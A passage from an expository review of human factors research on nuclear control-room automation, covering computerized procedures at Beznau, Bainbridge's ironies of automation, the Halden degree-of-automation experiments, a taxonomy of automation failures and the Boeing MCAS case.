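The cooling case shows that a computer can apply a rule correctly and still give bad advice. The plant's limit was a temperature drop of 55 degrees per hour. COMPRO calculated the average rate over the previous hour, which was within the limit, and indicated that the crew should release steam to cool the plant further. Over a shorter period, the operators saw a rate above 60 degrees per hour. They also knew that the emergency injection was adding cold water. Slow cooling was especially important because only one of the pumps that circulate water through the reactor was running.

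Suppose, for illustration, that the plant cools at 30 degrees per hour for 45 minutes, then at 100 degrees per hour for 15 minutes. The average over the hour is

(45 × 30 + 15 × 100) / 60 = 47.5 degrees per hour

This is below 55, so the step allows more cooling. If the rate stays at 100 for another 15 minutes, the last hour consists of 30 minutes at each rate:

(30 × 30 + 30 × 100) / 60 = 65 degrees per hour

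| Minutes since the fast cooling began | Current rate | Average over the last hour | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Changes from 30 to 100 | 30 | Yes |
| 15 | 100 | 47.5 | Yes |
| 21.4 | 100 | 55 | Just |
| 30 | 100 | 65 | No |

The crew would exceed the limit less than seven minutes after the check, even if it released no extra steam. If it followed the step and raised the rate to 150 degrees per hour, it would exceed the limit in less than four minutes.

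An average over a shorter period would react sooner but cause a different problem. Suppose the plant cools at 30 degrees per hour for 55 minutes, then at 100 degrees per hour for five. The average over the last five minutes is 100, which would stop the crew from cooling the plant, although the average over the hour is only about 36. Roth and O'Hara suggested that a shorter period might predict the future rate better, but noted that operators also consider what is about to happen. For example, if they know that someone will soon stop the emergency injection, they can expect the cooling to slow, which an average of past temperatures can't show.

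The cooling limit applies to an hourly average, so COMPRO's calculation showed whether the crew had already broken the limit. The crew needed to know whether it was about to break the limit, and the temperature trend graph on the operators' displays was better suited to that than a result of "satisfied" or "not satisfied".

### Less talk and shared understanding

The operators who objected to more cooling could do so only because the supervisor told them what he wanted done before anyone did it. A crew has a shared understanding when its members agree on what has happened to the plant, what they are trying to achieve and who is doing what. Each member has to know enough to recognize when someone else is making a mistake or lacks an important fact, but they don't all need to know the same details.

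When a supervisor reads out a step from a paper procedure and an operator answers, the supervisor gets the value, the rest of the crew learns how far the procedure has progressed, and anyone who disagrees can object. COMPRO provided only the value. To keep the crew informed and able to object, the supervisor had to decide what to tell them and remember to do it, and the operators had to listen for announcements while watching the panels.

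Supervisors differed in what they told the crew. One read out every main step and whether the plant satisfied it. Others announced only important steps, such as a change of procedure. A third approach was to describe the problem, the planned solution and the current goal in the supervisor's own words. One supervisor sometimes asked an operator for a value that was already on his own screen, so that the whole crew would hear it. Another said he occasionally had to repeat an order because the operators were absorbed in the panels.

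The clearest communication failure came during a steam line break. An alarm indicated abnormal pressure in a steam generator, and the operators at the panels identified the break and correctly closed the valves that isolate the steam lines, but they didn't tell the supervisor. By the time he reached the step that checks for such a break, the readings looked normal because the operators had already isolated the lines. He never learned during the scenario that a steam line had broken. The shift engineer, who came in later, worked it out from the alarm history and the panels but didn't tell him either.

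The omission did no harm because the operators had corrected the fault. It could have mattered if the supervisor had later needed to know why the valves were closed. For example, he might have ordered an operator to reopen them to cool the plant. The crew would then have depended on that operator's objection to prevent a mistake.

COMPRO was only partly to blame. With paper procedures, the supervisor would have asked the operators about the steam generators, giving them an obvious moment to mention the break. But the managers had also allowed operators to act without the supervisor's approval and had given little guidance about what to report. A crew with the same freedom could make the same mistake using paper procedures, and a firm rule to report every action might prevent it even with COMPRO.

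Less talk can mean worse teamwork, depending on what people stop saying. For example, a crew that exchanged only five remarks, including one about a closed valve, would share more of what matters than a crew that read out 40 values but never mentioned the valve. Research on flight crews by Orasanu and Fischer, which Roth and O'Hara cited, suggests that more effective teams sometimes talk less because their members know what their colleagues need to hear and when.

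The operators' accounts fit this view better than the idea that silence is harmful in itself. Most of those at the panels felt they understood the plant better with the new systems. Previously, they had been so busy supplying values to the supervisor that they had little attention left for the plant. With the new systems, they also talked more with each other. A couple felt they had lost the overall picture because they could no longer follow the procedure by listening. A crewmate of one of them disagreed, and thought the difference was that he knew the procedures better.

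Several crews said communication had been poor at the start of the week but was no longer a problem by the fourth day. In one crew, the supervisor had begun explaining goals instead of reading out steps, and the operators agreed this was better. The improvement is encouraging, but people who feel well informed can be mistaken. The supervisor who didn't know about the steam line break had no reason to feel uninformed. A stronger test would also ask crew members separately about the plant and the procedure, using the same questions, and compare their answers. Roth and O'Hara recommended experiments to measure each member's situation awareness and establish when operators may safely act without telling the supervisor.

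Having the crew work from different sources may also have an advantage. If the supervisor relies on COMPRO while the operators rely on alarms and meters, the crew has the kind of diversity that Woods recommended for diagnostic advisers. The crew benefits only if its members compare what they know. At Beznau, the engineer who knew that a sensor had failed could not correct the supervisor until he learned which procedure the supervisor was following.

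### Going back to paper

The instructors shut down all the computerized systems during a small leak of cooling water to see whether crews could manage without them. They did this when each crew had reached the tenth step of the first emergency procedure. The supervisors picked up the paper version, found their place and carried on. The shift engineers began checking the plant's main safety functions by hand, and the operators went back to reading out values. None of the five crews had much difficulty, but they said they missed the computers, especially the trend graphs.

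This was an easy test in several respects. The accident was simple, the computer failed before the crew had moved through several procedures, and the operators had long experience with paper but only a few days with COMPRO. A supervisor who loses the computer an hour into a complicated accident may have to reconstruct which procedures are still in force and which conditions still need monitoring. One supervisor worried that he would be less likely to remember his current step because COMPRO tracked it for him.

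The Beznau crews could recognize bad instructions partly because they knew what the procedures were meant to achieve, which they had learned from years of working through every step aloud. Roth and O'Hara asked whether new operators who trained with the computer would learn this as thoroughly, since the software works through the steps and nobody reads them out. The Beznau operators wanted to keep training with paper, both as a precaution and because it taught them more about the procedures. The managers planned to include a computer failure in every training period.

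### Procedures that carry out the steps

A procedure that carries out actions itself removes another reason for the crew to talk. Beznau's managers expected the crew to resume working together naturally after the first procedure, because later ones required the supervisor to order actions and watch for the results. If software carries out those actions, the supervisor no longer has to order them, and the operators lose the information an order contains and the chance to object before anything happens. In the cooling case, an automatic procedure could have released the steam as soon as the supervisor authorized the step.

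Such a procedure could still give the crew a chance to object, for example by pausing before important actions until the supervisor has announced them. But the pauses would slow the automation, and speed is part of its appeal. The crew might also still approve each action without checking it.

Researchers are also considering procedures in which the amount of automation changes as conditions change. In *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms*, Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024) argue that the influence of these adaptive procedures on operators could significantly affect safety. Adaptive automation is meant to keep workload manageable by doing more when operators are busy and less when they are not. However, the crew must also keep track of which steps the software is handling. If it carried out the last three steps but is waiting for an operator to carry out the fourth, everyone in the room needs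 to know that the operator must now act. Halden's experiments on procedure automation are part of the wider problem of how people work with, and take over from, a machine that controls the plant.

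## Automatic control and the return to manual operation

A procedure that carries out its own steps is added to a plant that already has many automatic devices. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list five kinds in one of the Halden project's simulators. Controllers hold readings such as pressure and temperature steady, and programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order. Interlocks block actions when they would be dangerous. Limitations keep readings within operating limits, and protections keep them within safety limits.

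Critics of automation worry mostly about the operators rather than the devices themselves. Operators no longer control the automated parts of the plant, but they have to take over when a device stops or does the wrong thing. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem.

### Bainbridge's argument

Much of the later work on this problem goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which pointed out that designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable. But designers also make errors, which become part of the equipment. They also leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. Nobody has planned these remaining tasks as a job, and they usually amount to watching the automation and taking over if it fails.

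Taking over from automatic control requires manual skill. To raise the temperature of a tank from 60 to 70 degrees, an experienced operator opens the steam valve by about the right amount and starts closing it before the temperature reaches 70, because heat already on its way will keep raising it. A novice waits for the gauge to read 70, sees it climb to 76, closes the valve too far and then has to open it again. Bainbridge wrote that manual skills deteriorate without use, particularly the refinements of how far to move a control and when. An experienced operator who has watched an automatic controller for years may therefore perform like a novice.

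Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the result, because a temperature that swings up and down could come from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy adjustment. The extra corrections add to the workload. Operators usually take over from automation when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than average when they are likely to have less.

Knowledge of how the plant behaves can fade as well. People recall most easily what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that they acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting on the plant and seeing what happens. Classroom lessons are a poor substitute. She noted a concern that supervisors of the first automated plants were relying on skills they had gained as manual operators, which the next generation would not have. If so, a plant could run well for a decade or two after automating before the harm appeared. Roth and O'Hara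 raised a similar concern about new operators at Beznau.

Operators also lose knowledge of the plant's present state when a machine is in control. Operators in manual control remember few raw readings but do remember the conclusions they have drawn from them, for example that a tank is refilling and will need attention in ten minutes. This knowledge takes time to build, and Bainbridge reported that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from a machine does not have that time and has to act on very little information.

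How much this matters depends on how quickly the failure develops. Bainbridge considered a reliable automatic response essential for failures that develop within seconds, giving a pressurized water reactor as an example, because even an operator who understood the situation perfectly would be too slow. She thought engineers should not build the process if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Where operators can leave the plant alone for several minutes, they have time to work out what is happening. For failures that develop at intermediate speeds, they may be able to gain time with responses they have practiced until they can perform them without thinking, which requires frequent sessions on a realistic simulator.

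### The trouble with monitoring

Bainbridge also doubted that operators could monitor automation effectively. She cited research showing that even motivated people cannot effectively watch a display that hardly ever changes for more than about half an hour. Alarms can reduce the need for constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. At Salem, more than an hour and a half passed before anyone noticed. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

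Bainbridge's deeper objection was that the operator had been given "an impossible task." A company installs a controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The controller may weigh more factors, and faster, than a person can follow, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. She asked why human judgment should be trusted to approve these decisions if it was not good enough to make them.

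That conclusion is too strong for many control tasks. An operator who could not calculate the best valve position can still see that a tank is overflowing. The argument applies better to decisions without an obvious right result, such as which of two damaged cooling systems to rely on. The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to control rooms, because a crew has several members, moves between tasks and receives alarms.

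Automation can also hide the signs that operators need. Suppose a tank develops a slow leak. The level controller opens the inlet valve a little further to keep the level normal, so nobody notices. The controller keeps compensating until the valve is fully open, and then the level drops with little warning. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously," and should monitor unusual movements in the readings they control. The experts who advised the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1992 wanted automation to fail gradually instead. An alarm set for when the valve is, say, 80 percent open can satisfy both demands, because the crew learns of the leak while the controller is still holding the level.

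Bainbridge's argument implies that the most reliable automation may require the most operator training, because operators get so little practice at work. She suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or using simulators where that was impractical. But instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted them to teach general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the control room to supply intelligence.

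The paper argues from other people's research and reports few measurements of its own. One study it cites found that operators performed worse with a computer aid, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Bainbridge also knew of an automated plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless management was present. This suggests that they valued their skill and wanted to keep it, but it doesn't show how much skill other operators had lost.

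### Turbine operators at Oskarshamn

Jonas Andersson, a Swedish human factors researcher working with Anna-Lisa Osvalder, looked for these problems among nuclear plant operators. He watched seven turbine operators from the Oskarshamn 3 plant through one-way glass during their annual training in a full-scope simulator at Studsvik, then interviewed them. *Levels of Automation and User Control* (2008) describes this field study, and *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems* (Andersson, 2010) reports what the operators told him.

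The plant's automatic turbine system can take the turbine from standstill to full operation through a series of stable states. In automatic mode, the system runs from one program sequence to the next. In step mode, it waits for the operators' command before each sequence. Operators can also bypass the system and operate the individual pumps and valves by hand.

The operators found the automatic mode hard to follow because it was so fast. They said the sequences could "run away from you" and leave them lost in the written procedure. Most of their difficulty came when a sequence stopped partway. The interface gave text labels for the conditions the system was checking, but it did not show which pumps and valves a sequence would affect. To find the fault, an operator had to consult wall panels, computers, paper tables and logic diagrams while going back to manual control. Faults were easier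 to find in step mode because the operator knew which sequence had just finished.

The operators therefore often chose step mode, which kept the machine's speed and accuracy but gave them time to check each result and read ahead. They could follow the process better and felt more in control when working by hand, but they expected to make more slips and worried about tunnel vision while working through pages of instructions.

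One operator had tripped the turbine during a test program when he started a sequence without first pressing the button that would have shown him an unfulfilled condition. In this system, unlike elsewhere in the control room, an unaccepted alarm could interfere with control of the plant. Andersson blamed this inconsistency, the poor visibility of the conditions, and operators' infrequent use of the system, which made them forget how it differed from the others.

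The operators had few chances to practice. The plant ideally started up once a year, and a full startup sequence took about two shifts. If two of the seven shift teams were picked at random each year, a given team would have a (5/7)³, or about 36 percent, chance of missing three years in a row. Simulator training was also annual and gave priority to emergencies. Operators said they felt insecure when they had to perform critical actions in the real plant.

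These accounts show how people can lose skill in a plant whose automation works well. However, they come from seven people, and Andersson did not measure whether operators who had gone longer without practice performed worse. Detailed written procedures also made up for some of the loss. The most direct consequence the operators described was economic, because a stalled start-up delays the plant's return to the grid.

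### Degree of automation

Bainbridge compared people who control a process with people who watch a machine do it. Most real designs lie between the two. The degree of automation is how much of a task a machine does, and researchers usually divide the task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An alarm filter works at the first stage, a diagnostic adviser at the second, a program that recommends opening a valve at the third, and an automatic controller at the fourth. The degree rises when a machine takes on later stages or does more of the work within a stage. For example, a program that acts unless the operator vetoes it has a higher degree than one that offers a list of options.

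The routine-failure trade-off is the prediction that a higher degree of automation will improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but make performance worse when it fails. Its supporters also call it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They expect worse performance during failures partly because operators lose situation awareness.

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested the prediction in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later explained in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that each experiment had to compare at least two degrees of automation and measure performance on the automated task. It also had to measure either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness before the failure.

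For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if more automation always goes with a higher score and −1 if it always goes with a lower one.

| Measure | Average agreement with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | −0.34 |
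| Performance on other tasks while it worked | 0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 (not significant) |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

The results match the prediction, although the benefit in routine work was more consistent than the harm after a failure, which only about half the experiments measured. The harm seemed most likely when the automation chose actions as well as analyzing information. If the same is true in control rooms, a program that identifies a broken tube is safer in this respect than one that also recommends which valves to close.

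Because the rankings depend on which differences were statistically significant, the averages show how consistently results went in one direction, not how large the differences were. A tau of −0.34 could come from delays of two seconds or of ten minutes. Results also varied between experiments. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), one of the 18, found higher situation awareness when a machine chose between options, the opposite of what the overall pattern suggests.

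A larger problem for control room designers is that only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students, as Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Two of the four recruited military personnel, one air traffic controllers and one airline pilots. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found an effect. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after the automation failed, and it found no effect either. The meta-analysis therefore provides almost no evidence about how professionals perform when automation fails. This is a reason to doubt that the trade-off applies to them, but one null result is too little to show that it does not.

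### A fault in a mock chemical plant

An experiment that Idaho National Laboratory ran for the design of new reactors shows the trade-off. In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) recruited 16 laboratory employees, only four of whom had experience as process operators. The participants ran a simulated chemical plant and had to keep seven tank levels, temperatures and concentrations within limits.

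Each participant used four versions. In the manual version, the participant ran the whole plant by hand. The intermediate version proposed corrections and carried them out if the participant agreed. The adaptable version let the participant hand over whole sections of the plant to automation, and the automatic version ran the whole plant. Participants trained until they could control the plant by hand for ten minutes without a shutdown, then completed four sessions on other days, with 20 minutes on each version per session.

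Each run included routine changes to customers' orders and pump faults that required the participant to step in. The table shows the average number of seconds the plant spent outside its limits. The figure for an order change is the sum of the published averages for the minute before, the minute of the change and the minute after, while the figure for a fault covers only the minute after it.

| Version | Around an order change | After a fault |
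|---|---|---|
| Manual | 24.5 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 16.6 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 9.4 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 5.5 | 16.7 |

This harm is more serious because participants did worse after losing the automation than when they worked without it from the start. It appeared within a 20-minute run, and participants also controlled the plant by hand in every session, so lost skill is an unlikely cause. The delay probably occurred because participants weren't following the plant closely when the fault happened, and because they had to switch the pump to manual before adjusting it, a step the manual version didn't require. The experiment can't separate the effect of reduced awareness from that of the extra step.

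Automation was still better overall if every second outside the limits counts the same. Compared with manual control, it reduced that time by 19.0 seconds per order change and increased it by 10.9 seconds per fault. Manual control would be better only if faults were more than about 1.7 times as common as order changes, or if a second outside the limits mattered more than about 1.7 times as much after a fault as after an order change. In a nuclear plant, faults are far rarer than routine changes, but mishandling a fault may do thousands of times more damage.

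The intermediate version looks attractive by this reasoning, because it was only 1.2 seconds slower than manual control after a fault and 7.9 seconds faster around an order change. Le Blanc and colleagues had hoped that adaptable automation would do better still by combining good routine performance with good handling of faults, but it performed well only in routine operation.

The evidence on situation awareness was mixed. When the researchers froze the simulation and asked which readings were outside their limits, participants scored lowest with manual control, at 6.83 out of 7, against about 6.95 for the other versions. But the question was easier with automation because there was usually nothing wrong to report. When asked what had happened in the past three minutes, participants scored highest with manual control, at 5.81 out of 6, but their scores with the other versions were within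 0.08 points of that. Such small differences cannot easily explain why people took nearly three times as long to bring the plant back within limits.

Emergency shutdowns of the simulated plant were also more frequent after faults with the automatic version, but one participant had 23 in 29 trials, roughly half the group's total. Le Blanc and colleagues acknowledged that their simulation was simple and that their participants had little or no nuclear background, and recommended repeating the work with nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator.

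### Four studies at Halden

Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project had already run several such studies. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning of the Halden project re-examined four of them, expecting to find the harm the theory predicted. They describe the result as a road to disillusionment.

The most ambitious automation, in a 2009 study, took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 percent of reactor power and did some basic monitoring, while the operators stepped in when equipment failed. The operators had never worked with automation that actively controlled the whole plant. If a high degree of automation puts people out of the loop, it should have done so in this study.

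The researchers searched the data for moments when situation awareness or task performance was unusually poor. They also used video, simulator logs, interviews and the judgments of a process expert, who pressed a button whenever the crew seemed to have lost touch with the plant. They identified 17 probable out-of-the-loop events and 127 cases in which the operators seemed to be in the loop. Specialists then examined each of the 17 events, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

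This is useful evidence against the idea that highly automated control leaves a crew helpless. However, the study varied the displays, staffing and scenario difficulty, not the degree of automation, and no crews started the plant by hand for comparison. Searching for unusually poor moments would also miss the harm if automation made every crew somewhat less aware throughout the start-up, because no single moment would stand out.

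The 1998 study used six scenarios that two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified as involving high or low automation. To keep the work realistic, the researchers did not switch devices on and off to vary automation. Any effect of automation was therefore mixed with the effects of other differences between the scenarios. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classification from records of what the devices had done, they found that they could justify almost any ranking by choosing a different index.

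In one hypothetical scenario, automatic devices act 30 times for ten seconds each, and the operators act five times. In another, two automatic controllers run without interruption for half an hour, and the operators again act five times. The first scenario is much more automated if automation is measured by the number of automatic actions, but the second is more automated if it is measured by how long automation was active. Neither measure is wrong, but they would lead a researcher to opposite conclusions about whether automation had helped.

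Jamieson and Skraaning took this as a sign that the degree of automation may be an abstraction that does not describe complicated work. They found similar doubts elsewhere, including in aviation, where several airlines had tried to define fixed levels of cockpit automation but gave them up because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that do not form a single scale. Although the six whole scenarios were difficult to rank, researchers can still rank several versions of one device if each version does everything the previous one does and something more.

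### The procedure experiments

The remaining two studies, from about 2002, did compare versions of the same computer-based procedure that automated different amounts of the work. In the first, which used a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, participants did routine work more efficiently with the automated procedures, as the theory predicts. The degree of automation had no significant effect on their handling of failures, situation awareness or workload.

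It is unclear how far this applies to licensed crews. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the participants in one place as mostly engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system, but in their summary table as licensed operators. The published test of routine performance is consistent with three versions and only six participants. With so few participants, the researchers could detect only a very large effect on failure performance.

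The other experiment is the main nuclear evidence against the trade-off. In Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, licensed crews followed realistic procedures to test the plant's pressure relief system in a full-scope simulator at Halden. They did this by hand and with three increasingly automated versions of a procedure system. In some runs, a valve failed to close. The crews handled such failures no worse with more automation, and their workload did not fall. Their situation awareness rose, whereas the trade-off predicts that it would fall.

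The evidence that awareness increased is harder to dismiss than a null result, but it is not overwhelming. The overall comparison of the four versions was on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.05), while a test for a steady rise from the least to the most automated version found a large effect. The published figures also imply more results than eight crews could supply if each crew gave one per version, so the analysis probably counted members of the same crew as separate cases. That would make the result less certain than the statistics suggest.

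In their own ratings, however, the operators reported more difficulty with out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, and this trend was clearly significant (p < 0.01). Jamieson and Skraaning gave it little weight because performance had not declined.

### Was it a proper test?

The two researchers concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems. Wickens and colleagues replied that the Halden experiment had not tested the model properly. In their view, its most important flaw was that the failure occurred in the plant, where a valve stuck, while the automated procedure system kept working. The harm the model predicts occurs when an aid disappears or makes an error, such as recommending a wrong step. A working, highly automated aid might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, so the absence of harm would not be surprising.

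Jamieson and Skraaning's publications show how easily the two kinds of failure can be confused. In their earlier table comparing this experiment with the meta-analysis, they entered the null result under routine performance and left the column for performance after a failure empty. In the published paper, they reported a null result for failure performance and said they had no measure of routine performance. Both descriptions make sense because the run involved a failure of the plant but not of the automation. However, only an automation failure tests the trade-off as the meta-analysis defined it.

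Wickens and colleagues added that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures, even if there was one.

Wickens and colleagues also objected to the experiment's measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were in the current situation. An operator can know that a relief valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, which was what mattered at Three Mile Island. They suspected that the measure partly reflected general knowledge of the plant, and would have preferred to freeze the simulator and ask operators for the current values. The objection is persuasive for detecting a stuck valve, but understanding an event also involves knowing which readings matter. General knowledge alone would not explain why the same operators scored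 higher with more automation.

They also complained that Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted the operators' ratings, even though these addressed the question most directly, and that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference in how they handled failures. They had acknowledged that their meta-analysis lacked experts in realistic settings, and they called it an open question whether the trade-off applies to nuclear crews.

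Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated some of these objections. They argued that other Halden experiments with very similar methods had found the effects their designers expected, so the methods were sensitive enough to detect effects. The awareness measure had responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in an experiment on teamwork. This is a reasonable defense of the measure's sensitivity, but it doesn't address the objection that the measure's questions are about the wrong thing, or the main dispute over which system failed. Jamieson and Skraaning later took up that dispute and drew up a taxonomy of automation failures.

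The critics are right that an experiment in which the aid never fails cannot refute a prediction about what happens when aids fail. But the Halden result still matters to a plant considering automated procedures, because equipment faults that occur while the procedure system is working should be far more common than failures of the system itself. For those faults, the experiment found no sign that more automation worsened licensed crews' performance, and some evidence that it helped.

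### What a few crews can show

A null result is informative only to the extent that the experiment would have found a harm large enough to matter. Suppose eight crews each handle one fault with automation and a comparable one without it. On average they are five seconds slower with automation, but the difference varies between crews with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average difference is

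5 ± 2.36 × 60 / √8, or about 5 ± 50 seconds

The result is far from statistically significant. It is compatible with automation making crews anything from 45 seconds faster to 55 seconds slower. This rules out a delay large enough to matter when crews have half an hour to respond, but not when they have two minutes. With 32 crews and the same spread, the margin of error would shrink to about 22 seconds, but few research programs can recruit that many.

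Researchers can get more from a small experiment by deciding beforehand how large a delay would be unacceptable, then reporting whether the confidence interval excludes it. They can also use Bayesian statistics to express how strongly the results favor no effect over an effect of a stated size. Another option is to combine several small experiments, if they measured the same thing. The Halden studies did not measure the same thing. One had no comparison with manual control, researchers could not rank the scenarios in another, and the procedure experiments used different participants and simulators.

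Even a large experiment of this kind would leave Bainbridge's argument about skill mostly untested, because licensed operators who try out new automation for a few days bring years of practice from a plant where they do more by hand. To test the argument, researchers would have to switch off the automation for these operators and for others who had spent those years watching it work, then compare how the two groups perform.

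## Showing operators what the automation is doing, and other remedies

The dispute over the Halden procedure experiment was about whether a stuck valve counts as a failure of automation. The question also matters when choosing a remedy, because information that helps operators with one kind of failure may be useless for another.

### How automation fails

After studying several airline accidents, Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that experiments relied too heavily on a sudden, unexplained loss of automation and left out more complicated failures. In 2024 they published a taxonomy to help researchers design realistic scenarios, then revised it in response to fifteen commentaries. It has three classes of automation failure and a separate class for human and organizational mistakes. The events in the table come from the commentators.

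| Class | What goes wrong | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | One component or function of the automation stops working | Ice on the instruments deprived Midwest Express Flight 490 of reliable airspeed readings |
| Systemic failure | Sensors, logic and devices interact badly, or meet conditions they were not designed for | Automatic devices contributed to different outcomes at similar plants in the Fukushima Daiichi disaster |
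| Interaction breakdown | The design does not fit what people can see or understand | The automatic throttle of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 entered a landing mode too early and cut the power |
| Human or organizational slip | Somebody misuses or misunderstands the automation | Somebody accidentally switched off an automatic function on Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 |

Emilie Roth, who contributed the Fukushima example, attributed the different outcomes to "race" and "corner" conditions. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two events happens first, while a corner condition occurs when several unusual circumstances coincide. Designers can miss both kinds of condition if they only test each device separately.

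These failures call for different information. Suppose, for example, that a simple controller keeps the water level in a steam generator steady by opening and closing a feedwater valve, and that a status display shows what the controller is doing.

| What has happened | What the status display shows | What the operator also needs |
|---|---|---|
| The level sensor has stuck at a high reading | Level high, closing valve | A reading from another sensor, and the flows of water in and steam out |
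| The controller has switched to a mode meant for low power | Closing valve | The current mode, what triggered it and how to leave it |
| Cold feedwater has shrunk the steam bubbles, so the level is falling although there is enough water | Level low, opening valve | The amount of water in the vessel, and a forecast of the level |

With the stuck sensor, showing operators more of the controller's logic could make things worse, because the logic is sound but relies on a false reading. With the cold feedwater, the sensor and the mode are both correct, but the controller is following a rule that gives a bad result in that situation, much as COMPRO did when it recommended that the Beznau crew cool the plant faster.

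The Boeing 737 MAX crashes began with a false sensor reading. Software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and a sensor indicated that the wing was at too steep an angle to the airflow. It did this for 8.5 seconds at a time and repeated it for as long as those conditions held. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) points out that the sensor indicated a stall from the start of the flight, while the aircraft was climbing and accelerating normally, so a person watching it would have concluded that it was wrong. Boeing's revised software acts only if two sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees, and only once per event. This deals with the faulty sensor, but the software now depends on five conditions instead of three, so its behavior is harder to predict.

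### Objections to the taxonomy

Several commentators found the classes hard to tell apart. Loft asked how a systemic failure caused by hidden logic differs from an interaction breakdown caused by a hidden mode. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that designers usually create hidden modes on purpose, even if unwisely, whereas errors in the logic are unintentional. That distinction is useful to someone investigating a design, but operators cannot see what the designers intended and would need much the same information in either case.

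Real events often belong to more than one class. Skraaning and Jamieson put the Turkish Airlines accident under both systemic failures and interaction breakdowns. Salem's frozen alarm tiles could fit almost any class, because the computer stopped updating them, nothing on the control room wall showed that it had stopped, and the most likely trigger was a mistyped command. A designer might still use the taxonomy as a checklist and ask, for each class, whether the crew would notice that kind of failure.

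Endsley and Caldwell objected that the taxonomy does not connect causes to effects. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that a classification is not meant to do so, and that a single chain of causes seldom explains an accident in a complex system. But they accepted Endsley's point that nobody had shown the classes affect people differently, and said that experiments were beginning at Halden on how operators respond to systemic failures.

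In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) objects more broadly that the idea of automation failure becomes less useful as people draw the boundary of the system more widely. Van Paassen and colleagues note that operators care about function and regard any fault that deprives them of the automation's support as an automation failure, even if an engineer might say that the faulty sensor or valve is not part of the automation. By that standard, the stuck valve at Halden was an automation failure if it kept the automated procedure from performing its function.

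Evidence on systemic failures is scarce in other fields too. Kanaan and Donmez used the taxonomy to classify 93 failures from experiments on automated driving. They counted 82 as interaction breakdowns, specifically unexpected or hidden modes, and found only two studies with systemic failures. Remedies that have worked in experiments may therefore have been tested on only some kinds of failure.

### Two meanings of transparency

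Automation transparency is the design principle that operators should be able to see what the automation is doing and why. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw considers providing this transparency the main job of human factors specialists. He thinks the interface has to make the automation's state and behavior clear both when the automation fails and when it works as designed but the result is unsafe.

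In some other fields, "transparency" means nearly the opposite. Someone who steers a robot from a distance may call the technology transparent if it works so smoothly that it seems not to be there. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) call this "seeing through" automation, as distinct from "seeing into" it. They suggest calling "seeing into" automation "apparency" to avoid confusion, but most researchers still use "transparency."

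MCAS was transparent only in the second sense. Boeing wanted the new aircraft to handle like earlier 737s so that pilots would need little retraining, and the software ran in the background. The company considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, but dropped it as a separate indicator. It also left the system out of the flight manual and the pilots' transition training. When false readings activated MCAS, the pilots had to counteract a system they could not see or understand.

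Invisible automation can also work very well. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids without the driver's help, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to explain each correction to the driver. They suggest that Boeing's MCAS might have been safe in the background if it had compared several sensors, among other changes. Whether to show operators what the automation is doing depends on whether they will ever have to step in. Designers have a commercial reason to assume that they won't, because a function that operators never see needs no training. Boeing's records show that it worried about the training and certification that a "new function" might require. Skraaning and colleagues warned nuclear regulators to watch for the same commercial motive.

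### Transparency in the simulator

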